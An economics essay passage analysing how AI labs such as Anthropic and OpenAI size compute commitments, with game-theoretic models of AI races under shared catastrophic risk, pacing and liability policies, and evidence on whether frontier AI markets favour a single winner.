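Suppose the firm in the table orders $300 billion of capacity and earns $3 for each dollar of capacity that customers use. It needs demand of at least $100 billion to pay the bill. Median demand is exactly that, so if the firm has no cash reserves, the order that minimises expected costs gives it a 50% chance of bankruptcy, even before it has paid its staff.

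To be able to pay in all but the worst 10% of cases, the firm must keep its order to

Q = B + m·D₁₀,

where B is its cash reserves, m is the revenue from each dollar of capacity in use, and D₁₀ is the 10th percentile of demand, here $33 billion. With no reserves and m = 3, it can order $100 billion. If competition cut m to 2, it could order only $67 billion, while reserves of $50 billion would add $50 billion to either figure. High margins thus encourage large orders twice over, because they raise the cost of a shortage and also help the firm to survive a surplus.

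Amodei made the same connection in December 2025. According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, he said that his margins basically determine how much of a buffer the company has, and that Anthropic wants to be confident even in a 10th-percentile outcome. In The Decoder's fuller version of the remark, he was talking about whether Anthropic could pay for what it had bought, not about ordering only the 10th percentile of demand. In the example, the firm that passes this test orders three times the 10th percentile of demand, and demand still exceeds its order half the time.

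A strict 10% limit is only a rule of thumb. The firm could instead treat bankruptcy as one more cost. If a shortage costs $9 per dollar of missing capacity, a surplus costs $1 per dollar of excess capacity, and bankruptcy would also destroy a business worth $1 trillion, the best order is about $148 billion. This is half the newsvendor order, and it still carries a 20% chance of bankruptcy. For the cautious order of $100 billion to be best, the business at risk would have to be worth about $2 trillion.

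On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei gave a more dramatic example. Anthropic's annual revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold each year. At that rate it could reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, while at fivefold growth it would reach $250 billion. If the company bought $1 trillion a year of computing power and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save it.

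The $800 billion case is fatal because he set the computing bill equal to all expected revenue. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic earned a little over $2 for each dollar it spent on computing power in the second quarter of 2026. At a ratio of two to one, a 20% shortfall would be easy to survive, but a one-year delay would not, because revenue would be $100 billion against a bill of $500 billion. His argument therefore holds better for mistakes about timing, which are common in AI forecasts, than for a modest shortfall.

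Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, objected that buying more is worthwhile if a competitor is doing so. Amodei replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first. In the contest models, spending less than its rivals only lowers a firm's chance of winning, but if those rivals can go bankrupt, the firm may also win by outlasting them. However, bankruptcy wouldn't necessarily remove a lab from the race. Its shareholders would lose their money, but its chips, models and staff could go to a new owner, who might get them cheaply and be a stronger competitor.

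### When someone else bears the loss

Limited liability caps shareholders' losses in bankruptcy at what they have invested. Suppose a company with $20 billion in cash can sign a contract for $100 billion of computing power. The capacity will bring in $150 billion if demand is strong and $30 billion if it is weak. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the contract brings in $90 billion on average, so its NPV is −$10 billion.

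The shareholders may want it anyway. With strong demand they end up with $70 billion. With weak demand the company has only $50 billion to pay a $100 billion bill, so it fails and they get nothing. Their stake is worth $35 billion on average instead of $20 billion. The supplier expects to lose $25 billion, since half the time it receives only half of what it is owed. Economists call this risk shifting, and it is strongest when a company is already close to failure and its shareholders have little left to lose.

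A supplier or lender that foresees this will charge for it. In the example, the supplier would break even only if it were owed $150 billion instead of $100 billion. The shareholders would then keep only their original $20 billion if demand were strong, so their stake would be worth $10 billion on average and they would refuse the deal. Limited liability therefore increases the bet only if creditors underestimate the risk, or if someone has another reason to accept it.

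Chip suppliers have another reason to take on this risk, which is that they profit from the equipment sold. According to the research group Epoch AI, Broadcom and Google have agreed to absorb part of the losses if Anthropic, or the data-centre company Fluidstack, stops paying. This makes the debt cheaper, and both firms benefit when data centres install more of the chips they design together. In the example, a supplier that makes $30 billion of profit on the equipment can absorb the expected loss of $25 billion and still gain $5 billion. The deal is then good by the benchmark of joint value, because part of the $100 billion price was profit, not cost. Forlini puts the potential financing for Anthropic at $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

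Heavy obligations can also make a company more willing to gamble on reaching a threshold. When a company can meet its commitments only if AI makes a large leap, its shareholders gain far more from a long shot than from a safe project with a modest return, because most of that modest return would go to creditors.

### How AI companies sized their purchases in 2026

Anthropic's caution led to a shortage of capacity. In December 2025, Sources reported, Amodei did not know whether annual revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion the next year. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. This doesn't prove that he should have ordered more capacity, since an order sized to avoid bankruptcy will often turn out too small. Amodei had said in February that a lab makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it. Anthropic's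 third quarter was an exception, because the company had underestimated demand but lost money by buying the missing capacity late.

Anthropic has since made much larger commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the total from a filing of 10 November and breaks it down by due date, which is more useful for judging the risk of bankruptcy. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion, so it could pay that bill even if its revenue halved. About $381 billion more falls due between then and the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year. To keep earning $2 for every dollar of these payments, Anthropic would need more than three times its recent revenue.

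Its customers have promised very little of that. Kahn reports that many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and that in June customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services. The company is offering discounts to those who sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts. These would raise the 10th percentile of demand and make its orders less risky.

OpenAI limits the risk differently. Its capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage and sometimes behind, so it works with partners instead of owning data centres and keeps its contracts flexible, according to a company statement quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI's 2026 'focus' is 'practical adoption'*. Both practices make surplus capacity cheaper, which by the newsvendor rule justifies a larger order. The compute spending OpenAI presented to investors rose from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July (Stan,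 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Over the same period, its projected cash burn improved to $278 billion, so it apparently expected higher revenue or lower costs elsewhere to more than offset the increase.

We should treat these accounts with some caution, because both companies were trying to persuade investors that they were prudent. Amodei said some competitors had not "written down the spreadsheet", but he refused to name them. His company's commitments are now as large as those he was warning about, though they run for up to 19 years.

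Suppliers have to guess demand even earlier than the labs do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned at an event on 16 November that many suppliers were planning around the same few buyers (Duprey, 2026, *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*). If three suppliers each build enough to fill the same $100 billion order, two-thirds of the capacity will need another customer. Altman also said that chipmakers were projecting more chips than OpenAI expected to use (EconoTimes, 2026, *SpaceX Outlook Assumes No Future Compute Sales to OpenAI, Musk Says*). Two days after the event, Elon Musk said that SpaceX's forecasts assumed no future sales of computing power to OpenAI.

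## When a catastrophe would hit winner and losers alike

A company's bankruptcy can help its rivals, but a catastrophe caused by AI, such as a loss of control over a very capable system, might ruin the company responsible, its rivals and everyone else. In several models, this shared risk may not make companies more cautious, because a company that holds back is still exposed to the risk its rivals create.

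Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, labs differ in capability, safety precautions slow them down, and a lab may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster. Suppose complete safety slows a lab by one unit of speed, and 60% safety, meaning a 40% chance of disaster if that lab wins, slows it by 0.6 units. Suppose also that each lab values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 0.5 and a disaster at zero.

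If the leader is 0.2 units ahead and chooses 60% safety, the second lab can overtake it by choosing slightly less than 40%. Winning this way is worth almost 0.4 to the second lab, while losing is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it overtakes. The leader can stay in front only with safety of 40% or less. With a lead of 0.5 units, it could choose complete safety and still stay in front. If each lab thought losing was as bad as a disaster, the leader with the 0.2-unit lead could stay in front only with safety of 20% or less.

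### How the loss cancels out

In that model, labs choose how careful to be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which David Tan revised in May 2026, considers when to deploy a system whose chance of being safe is already fixed. Two players can each deploy AGI by paying a cost I. With probability p the system is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise both players lose D. If one deploys, their payoffs are:

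leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − p)D, is the same in both lines. A player that expects its rival to deploy compares leading with following, so the loss cancels out. Leading becomes the better choice once V reaches the pre-emption threshold,

I / [p(1 − 2S)],

which doesn't contain D. To break even, the leader needs a payoff of at least zero, which requires V to be at least

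[I + (1 − p)D] / [p(1 − S)].

Suppose deployment costs $1 trillion, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each firm $20 trillion, and the follower gets nothing. The pre-emption threshold is then 1/0.8 = $1.25 trillion, while the break-even value is (1 + 4)/0.8 = $6.25 trillion. The firms' expected payoffs, in trillions of dollars, are:

| Value of a safe system | Deploying first | Letting the rival deploy | Neither deploying |
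|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | −2.6 | −4 | 0 |
| 6.25 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 11.25 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

Between $1.25 trillion and $6.25 trillion, a firm that expects its rival to deploy does better by deploying first, even though it expects to lose money. Tan calls this range the suicide region. Deployment raises the two firms' joint payoff only above $11.25 trillion, because a catastrophe costs them a combined $40 trillion.

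A worse catastrophe makes the region wider. If D were $40 trillion, the break-even value would rise to $11.25 trillion, while the pre-emption threshold would stay at $1.25 trillion. Tan's third proposition states this result, but its formula has the wrong sign. In the formula, the pre-emption threshold minus the break-even value increases with D, but it is the break-even value minus the pre-emption threshold that increases.

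Past investment makes the problem worse. If a firm has already spent $0.9 trillion of the $1 trillion and can't recover it, only the remaining $0.1 trillion counts towards its decision, and the pre-emption threshold falls to $0.125 trillion. By this reasoning, companies that have already built their data centres have less reason to hesitate than those that have yet to pay for theirs.

The thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment. Tan lets the value of AGI fluctuate, as in the real-options models, but the fluctuations don't affect either threshold, so the model leaves out the value of the option to wait, which could be large. Tan assumes that each further year of safety research removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. If two years of research leave a 20% risk, a third year would cut it to about 9%, and the break-even value would fall from $6.25 trillion to about $3.1 trillion.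 We can't use the model to estimate how much of that gain a firm would give up to stay ahead of a rival, or how much earlier it would build.

### If the rival might hold back

The cancellation leaves out the case in the last column of the table, where the rival would never deploy first. If a safe system is worth $3 trillion, a firm in that case gets zero by waiting and loses $2.6 trillion by deploying, so it should wait. Both firms deploying is an equilibrium, and so is both waiting. Which one happens depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

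The shared loss D then matters, because it determines how valuable AGI must be before a firm would break mutual restraint. With D at $20 trillion, restraint can hold as long as AGI is worth no more than $6.25 trillion; with D at zero, the limit is $1.25 trillion. Tan's result that the size of the catastrophe has no effect thus depends on assuming that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan defends this assumption as a description of a race already under way, and contrasts it with a 2025 RAND model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues. In that model, players decide whether to race at all, and mutual restraint is stable if the loss from a catastrophe would exceed the advantage of being first.

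Some evidence suggests that the heads of AI companies see room for restraint. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Both answers fit a game in which a firm would wait if it could be sure the others would too. They are weak evidence, though, because neither company had to act on its answer.

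The loss also doesn't cancel out if the firms think their systems differ in safety. Suppose a firm believes that its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Going first would reduce its expected loss from a catastrophe by $2 trillion, which is more than the cost of deployment, so it should deploy even if its system were worth nothing. If it instead thought the rival's system was 90% safe, it would wait until its own system was worth $3.75 trillion.

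A larger D speeds up a firm that trusts itself more than it trusts its rivals. Tan therefore argues that a limited disaster might accelerate the race instead of stopping it, unless it also led to new rules. That seems plausible for companies whose founders entered the field because they distrusted the existing labs. But a disaster could also make a company less sure of its own system, which would have the opposite effect.

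### Three labs with a shared hazard

A lab chooses how fast to develop AI as well as whether to deploy it. Gan estimates how much faster three labs go when they compete. His model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three would have earned.

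The labs also compete for a prize. If lab n finishes the takeoff period at time Tₙ, its chance of winning is

pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) / Σₘ e^(−κTₘ),

where the sum runs over all the labs and κ measures how much an early arrival helps. This is called a logit contest. Unlike in Tullock's formula, only the differences between the labs' dates matter, so everyone's odds stay the same if all of them arrive a month earlier. Gan sets κ at 0.075 a month, which means that a lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning. The prize makes up half of the industry's final value, and the labs keep the other half whoever wins.

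Slower research gives safety research more time. Gan therefore asks how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard over the takeoff period to be worthwhile. If the three labs could agree on a common rule to maximise their joint value, a month's delay would reduce that value only by the discount rate ρ, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. They should wait whenever the delay reduces the total hazard by at least that much.

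A lab choosing alone requires a much larger reduction, for two reasons. Its research endangers all three labs but it counts only its own loss, a third of the total. Gan calls this the hazard externality. A delay also lowers the lab's chance of winning the prize. With N labs and a prize that makes up a share w of the industry's value, the required reduction becomes

Nρ + κ(N − 1)w.

For three labs, the first term is 0.75% and the second 7.5%, so each lab waits only if delay removes about 8.3% a month, 33 times as much as under the common rule. The labs then devote 50% of their computing power to capability research and complete the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they would devote 0.06% to capability research and take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

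The contest seems to explain most of the difference, but how much depends on the order of the calculation. If the prize no longer depends on speed, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If each lab first has to count all the hazard that it creates, the risk falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only 39% of the original gap. The two causes reinforce each other, so no single figure is the correct share. The split also depends on how dangerous a full-speed race is:

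| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Contest's share of the gap, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk are both assumptions. Gan took them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that racing labs would take 18 months. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain an 18-month takeoff, given everything else in it, but it can't confirm that competition would produce one.

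No value of κ would make a 50% research share an equilibrium if the takeoff period lasted less than about 13 months or the risk at full speed were below about 12%. With a 10% risk, for example, discounting and the hazard externality would push labs past a 50% share even without a contest for the prize. Gan notes that the median probability of catastrophe in surveys of AI researchers is 5% to 10%. Those figures aren't directly comparable, because a full-speed race would be more dangerous than average, but they are a reason to doubt the larger shares in the table.

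A slower race does not reduce investment in this model, because computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs decide. It grows eightfold over 18 months and nearly 2,900-fold over 69 months. Under the common rule, almost all of it serves customers. Companies would build that much only if customers paid for it, but the model leaves out those payments. If customers wanted less, capacity would grow more slowly and the takeoff period would last even longer.

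### The number of labs

In Gan's main calculation, each lab races harder when there are more labs. Two labs devote 11% of their computing power to research and take about 28 months, with a 53% risk. With four labs, the share rises to 95%, the time falls to less than 15 months, and the risk rises to 81%. Each new lab also adds its own computing power to the industry's total.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find an effect in the same direction when the industry's total resources are fixed. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays arrival. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes a disaster more likely once AGI arrives.

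They also find a critical number of firms, below which each firm expects to gain from AGI and above which the firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value. As in Tan's model, a firm that dropped out would still be exposed to a disaster caused by the others. Racing is therefore a poor guide to what companies expect, because a company might spend heavily on something it would prefer nobody to build.

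In the same model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. Whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster once AGI arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public competitor could each improve welfare in some circumstances. Mergers could also raise prices for customers, a harm that a model of AGI risk alone would not include.

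### When rivals can see each other stop

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* treats a rival's decision to continue as a choice rather than assuming it. Two firms improve their technology at the same speed until each stops for good. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and its hazard rate depends on the more advanced of the two technologies. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard disappears and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

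A firm that continues raises its future profits but risks a catastrophe that would wipe them all out. If its rival has stopped, it should also stop once the hazard rate of catastrophe exceeds the percentage rate at which its own progress raises its profits. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither continues past the point where this condition is met for two equally advanced firms. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then want to stop as well.

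A firm whose own progress raised its profits by 50% a year would stop only if the chance of disaster exceeded a third a year. If progress multiplied profits tenfold a year, as fast as Anthropic's revenue had been growing in early 2026, the chance would have to exceed 90% a year. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, so they accept risks that the public probably wouldn't.

A firm that stops may fall behind for a while if its rival is slow to notice. In one of the paper's examples, profits rise at a rate of 50% a year with a firm's own progress and fall at 25% with its rival's. The discount rate is 10%, and a disaster has a 63% chance of happening within a year. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if a firm would take more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival had stopped. For technology that dangerous, slow detection alone is unlikely to keep rational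 firms racing.

Distrust does more damage, as Fudenberg and Koh show by adding a chance that the rival is irrational and will never stop. With an average detection time of two years, their formulas imply that if each firm thinks the other has less than about a 9% chance of being rational, they always race until disaster. Between 9% and 17%, they may stop at once or race forever. If each gives the other a 50% chance, two rational firms have at most a 4% chance of never stopping.

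Faster detection can backfire when trust is low, because it lets a firm keep racing until it sees proof that the other has stopped. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational. If detection takes three years, they can agree to stop together. If it takes one year, each prefers to wait for proof, so neither stops. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival would soon follow.

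Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, models firms that can slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster can happen only while the most advanced AI is ahead of it. The firms can therefore avoid all risk by pacing themselves, which means advancing no faster than safety research.

Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 50% a year, its rival's lowers them by 45%, and safety research advances at half of full speed. Racing together would then add 5% a year to each firm's profits, and pacing together would give up half of that. If the hazard when AI is ahead of safety is below 2.5% a year, the firms would rather race together than pace together, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium. Between 2.5% and 25%, constant racing and permanent pacing are both equilibria. Above 25%, a firm would slow down for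 a while even if its rival kept racing, so constant racing by both is no longer an equilibrium.

In the middle range, the threat of a race can hold the firms to the slower pace. If one speeds up, the other does too, and both end up worse off. The threat is weaker if labs can hide their progress until they release a model. With a 10% discount rate, the formulas in the paper give the longest period of secrecy at which pacing survives:

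| Hazard while AI is ahead of safety | Longest period of secrecy |
|---|---|
| 3% a year | 3.5 months |
| 5% a year | 16 months |
| 10% a year | 3.8 years |

By these figures, keeping models secret for a few months would prevent pacing only if labs thought the risk was small. But the paper counts only the danger from released models, and a lab could also lose control of a model it was keeping secret.

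### What would slow the spending

None of these models lets a firm choose how much to build. Tan fixes the cost of deployment, Gan assumes computing power grows at a set rate, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have firms divide resources they already have. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, development costs nothing. We therefore have to judge a policy's effect on capex from its effect on the reward for speed.

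Tan proposes making the leader liable. A regulator would require a company to post money before deploying AGI, and the company would forfeit it if the system was unsafe. Because only the leader pays, this loss doesn't cancel out. In the $20 trillion example, a liability of $40 trillion would raise the pre-emption threshold to $11.25 trillion, the value at which deployment benefits the two firms jointly.

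Tan accepts that nobody could post $40 trillion, but argues that a smaller sum would still help. The sum could also be smaller than his formula suggests, because the formula assumes that the leader forfeits the money only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which has a 20% chance. Elsewhere he proposes that a company should forfeit the money whenever it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Deploying an uncertified system would then always incur the penalty, so $8 trillion would have the same effect as $40 trillion, though no company could pay that either.

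Sharing the prize would affect investment more directly, as in the contest models. In Tan's example, though, giving the follower 20% of the value would raise the pre-emption threshold only from $1.25 trillion to $2.1 trillion, and the suicide region would disappear only when the share reached 44%. To remove that region, a windfall clause, in which companies promise in advance to share very large profits, would have to give the loser nearly half of the value. Companies might resist such a promise most strongly when they expected to win.

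A common rule on speed works in Gan's model because it leaves every lab's position in the race unchanged. If only one lab cut its research to the level set by the rule, its two rivals would reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if the rule bound all three labs. A voluntary pledge to follow the rule would not last, since each lab would gain by breaking it.

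Safety requirements reduce the risk of catastrophe less if they don't also limit speed. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls and audits, which doesn't limit how fast they develop. Gan finds that if every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the labs would also race faster, and the risk would fall to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would bring it down to 4%.

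Greater openness can help or hurt, depending on what rivals learn:

- In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms learn whether a rival has slowed down, which usually makes restraint easier.
- In *Racing to the Precipice*, labs learn how capable the others are, and this makes a disaster more likely. A lab that knows its rival is close behind has to cut its precautions.
- Tan expects monitoring to calm the race while both sides are far from AGI, but to provoke a rush when one side sees that the other is about to deploy.
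- If labs published all their discoveries at once, Gan finds that they would slow to the pace of the common rule, since none could get ahead. Foreign rivals would also learn of the discoveries, which his model leaves out.

Full publication would probably reduce capex more than the other options, for the same reason that imitation slows a patent race. It might leave too little investment even in research that is safe and useful.

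### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the existing companies' profits. The models don't rule this out, since a rule that lowers the risk by slowing every lab could also keep new labs out.

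Anthropic then slowed down on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. He also outlined a law that would bind all frontier labs. It would let the government block risky training and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

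In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, roughly a twentieth of its length. The estimate is consistent with Gan's result that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but the two figures measure different things, and Gan took his main inputs from the AI Futures Project. The estimate also doesn't rule out a larger indirect effect if other labs followed. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a visible slowdown is valuable mainly because rivals may respond to it.

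The delay probably has little effect on Anthropic's spending, because the company still has to pay for the computing power it has reserved. If $10 billion of chips sat idle for six weeks, Anthropic would waste about $350 million at the 30% yearly user cost in the first section's example. But the company has recently been short of capacity, so it may be able to use the chips to serve customers until training begins. A mandatory wait for every lab would be more likely to reduce orders for new chips, especially if it lasted long enough for the chips to lose much of their value before training began.

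## Is there one winner in frontier AI?

How hard the labs race and how much they would lose by slowing down depend on what share of the value goes to the first firm and how long that firm keeps it. So far the winner's share has been an assumption. The AI industry now has several years of evidence about it, though that evidence covers more than one prize.

### Forces that favour a single winner

Korinek and Vipra (2024) note in *Concentrating Intelligence* that training a frontier model has a large fixed cost, while adapting it to a particular use costs less and answering one more query costs very little. Doubling a lab's customers therefore halves its training cost per customer. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so a lab that has paid to train it can enter many markets cheaply.

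The number of labs such a market can support depends on whether training costs or revenue grow faster. Suppose customers pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and staying at the frontier costs a lab $15 billion a year. Four equal labs can break even. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples while the $60 billion only doubles, only two can.

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier models had roughly tripled every year, but in 2024 they couldn't tell whether profits would keep up. Revenue has kept up so far. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. But The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* reports that Anthropic's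 growth slowed in the third quarter, and *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company warned in its own filing that growth may slow sharply. If revenue stops growing before training costs do, some labs will have to drop out.

Social networks became near-monopolies partly because people wanted to be where their friends were. That effect is weak for AI models, since a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins. Customers generate data that a lab can use to train its next model, but Korinek and Vipra don't consider this the main source of improvement. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can favour a lagging firm if each extra batch of data is worth much less than the one before. Users' reluctance to switch products has a stronger effect, and it protects whichever lab is ahead.

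AI that speeds up AI research could matter more than any of these, because it can cause a lead to compound, unless further progress gets harder too quickly. Google said in 2024 that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs.

A lab could also try to keep computing power away from its rivals. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and in October 2024 OpenAI required new investors not to fund its competitors. Such arrangements haven't shut Anthropic out. Microsoft and Amazon have now invested in both labs, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI's commitments to buy computing power at $750 billion, not far below Anthropic's. Neither lab can cut off the other's supply, but together they may leave less computing power for smaller labs.

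### When a lead grows and when it shrinks

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's (2026) report for the research organization RAND, works out when an early lead in AI becomes permanent. The model compares two economies, not two companies, and assumes that AI can do any job a person can. It tracks the gaps between the leader and the follower in the quality of their technology, how widely they use it, and their computing hardware. Left alone, these gaps change at yearly rates λ_x, λ_z and λ_h respectively. A negative rate means the follower is catching up.

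The gaps also affect one another. Using AI more widely improves the technology, with strength β, because developers learn from its use. Better technology in turn leads to wider use, with strength ρ. Higher income pays for more hardware, with strength μ. If investment responds quickly, even a small lead will grow when any of these conditions holds:

- **λ_x > 0.** Better AI speeds up its own improvement by more than imitation slows the leader's advantage.
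- **βρ > λ_xλ_z, with plentiful hardware.** Technology and use reinforce each other faster than their gaps close.
- **βμ > λ_x(λ_h + μ), with scarce hardware.** The leader's income buys hardware, which allows wider use, better technology and still more income.

In one of Sytsma's illustrations, each gap would close at 15% a year on its own, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. If hardware were plentiful, βρ would be 0.08, well above λ_xλ_z at 0.0225, and the lead (measured in logarithms) would double about every five years. But hardware is scarce here, so the third condition applies. βμ is 0.01, below the 0.015 on the other side of that condition, so the lead shrinks, taking about 30 years to halve. If μ were 0.1, the lead would grow, doubling every 14 years. A chip shortage holds the leader back at first, but it can protect the leader later if the leader uses its income to buy enough of the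 new chips.

Sytsma also ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the lead was growing, but after 20 years the leader was only about 30% richer on average.

These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the parameters, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λ_x from the range −0.3 to 0.5, so nearly two-thirds of the runs had self-improving AI by assumption. Those runs produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps. By my calculation from the published counts, nearly 80% of the runs with self-improving AI reached such a gap, compared with about 5% of the others.

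Companies probably catch up with each other faster than countries do, since knowledge spreads easily between labs. A lagging lab can also raise money from investors, so it doesn't need high income to buy hardware. But labs reinvest a far larger share of their income than countries do. Sytsma's highest value of μ corresponds to spending 10% of national income on AI infrastructure, while Anthropic spent about 60% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026.

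### Why leads have been short

When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4, and several of them were free to download. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. When users compared answers from the first- and fourth-ranked labs, they preferred the first-ranked lab's answer only about 58% of the time.

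If products are this similar, sellers undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of serving a customer. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought AI was close to it in 2024. But a lab that charges so little can't recover its training costs. Many digital platforms lost money for years before one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits, so fierce competition may be a stage on the way to a single winner. In mid-2026, Anthropic's revenue was about twice its computing costs, which suggests that the leading labs had avoided the most severe price competition without becoming monopolies.

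*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace where a software developer can switch models by changing one string of code. In the median week, the ten largest model versions took 88% of paid revenue. But a frontier version typically lost half its share within twelve weeks, mostly to newer models from rivals. Looking at a single week's shares would therefore make the leaders seem much more secure than they are.

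The price of a given level of ability on OpenRouter fell by about 70% a year, mainly because new models offered better value. Sellers rarely cut the prices of existing models.

OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy. Zhang and colleagues expect companies that have tested a model and built it into their systems to switch more slowly. People who use a lab's own app usually get its new model automatically, so the lab keeps them as customers when it replaces the old one. A lab may therefore hold its market position much longer than any of its individual models does.

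Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what a lab can charge for abilities that were new last year. The best ones in late 2026 are Chinese and some months behind the leading models, so they can't satisfy a customer who needs the best model available. A longer lag gives a lab more time to charge a premium for being ahead.

*The AGI Windfall Mirage* (Graylin, 2026) argues that most of the economy needs only cheap, good-enough AI, so the first lab to reach AGI would capture little of its value. Graylin cites a study he co-wrote of 51 business projects, which attributed differences in their success to the organization and never to the choice of model. That is evidence that many customers could switch models without losing much, but it doesn't show how much they would pay for a better one. Graylin also dismissed much of Anthropic's revenue as a temporary frenzy, but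 the company's annualized revenue rose from $44 billion to $81 billion over the next five months.

Even a lab that won the whole model market might not earn much from it. Its chip suppliers could charge more, or free open-weight models could force it to pass most of the gains on to customers. A high market share therefore wouldn't justify heavy spending unless the profits were also large.

### The leading labs in late 2026

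Labs often report a revenue run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. The first two rows below come from You and Bye. In the last row, Anthropic's figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and OpenAI's comes from Parekh.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | about $21 billion | 30% |
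| July–August 2026 | $65 billion | about $40 billion | 62% |
| October–November 2026 | $81 billion | about $70 billion | 54% |

OpenAI's latest figure is disputed. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion, which would put Anthropic's share at 62%. According to Axios, the $70 billion figure includes the full value of sales through partners, as Anthropic's figure does, so it is better for comparing the two companies. OpenAI's August figure probably uses the narrower method. If so, Anthropic's apparent loss of share since then isn't real.

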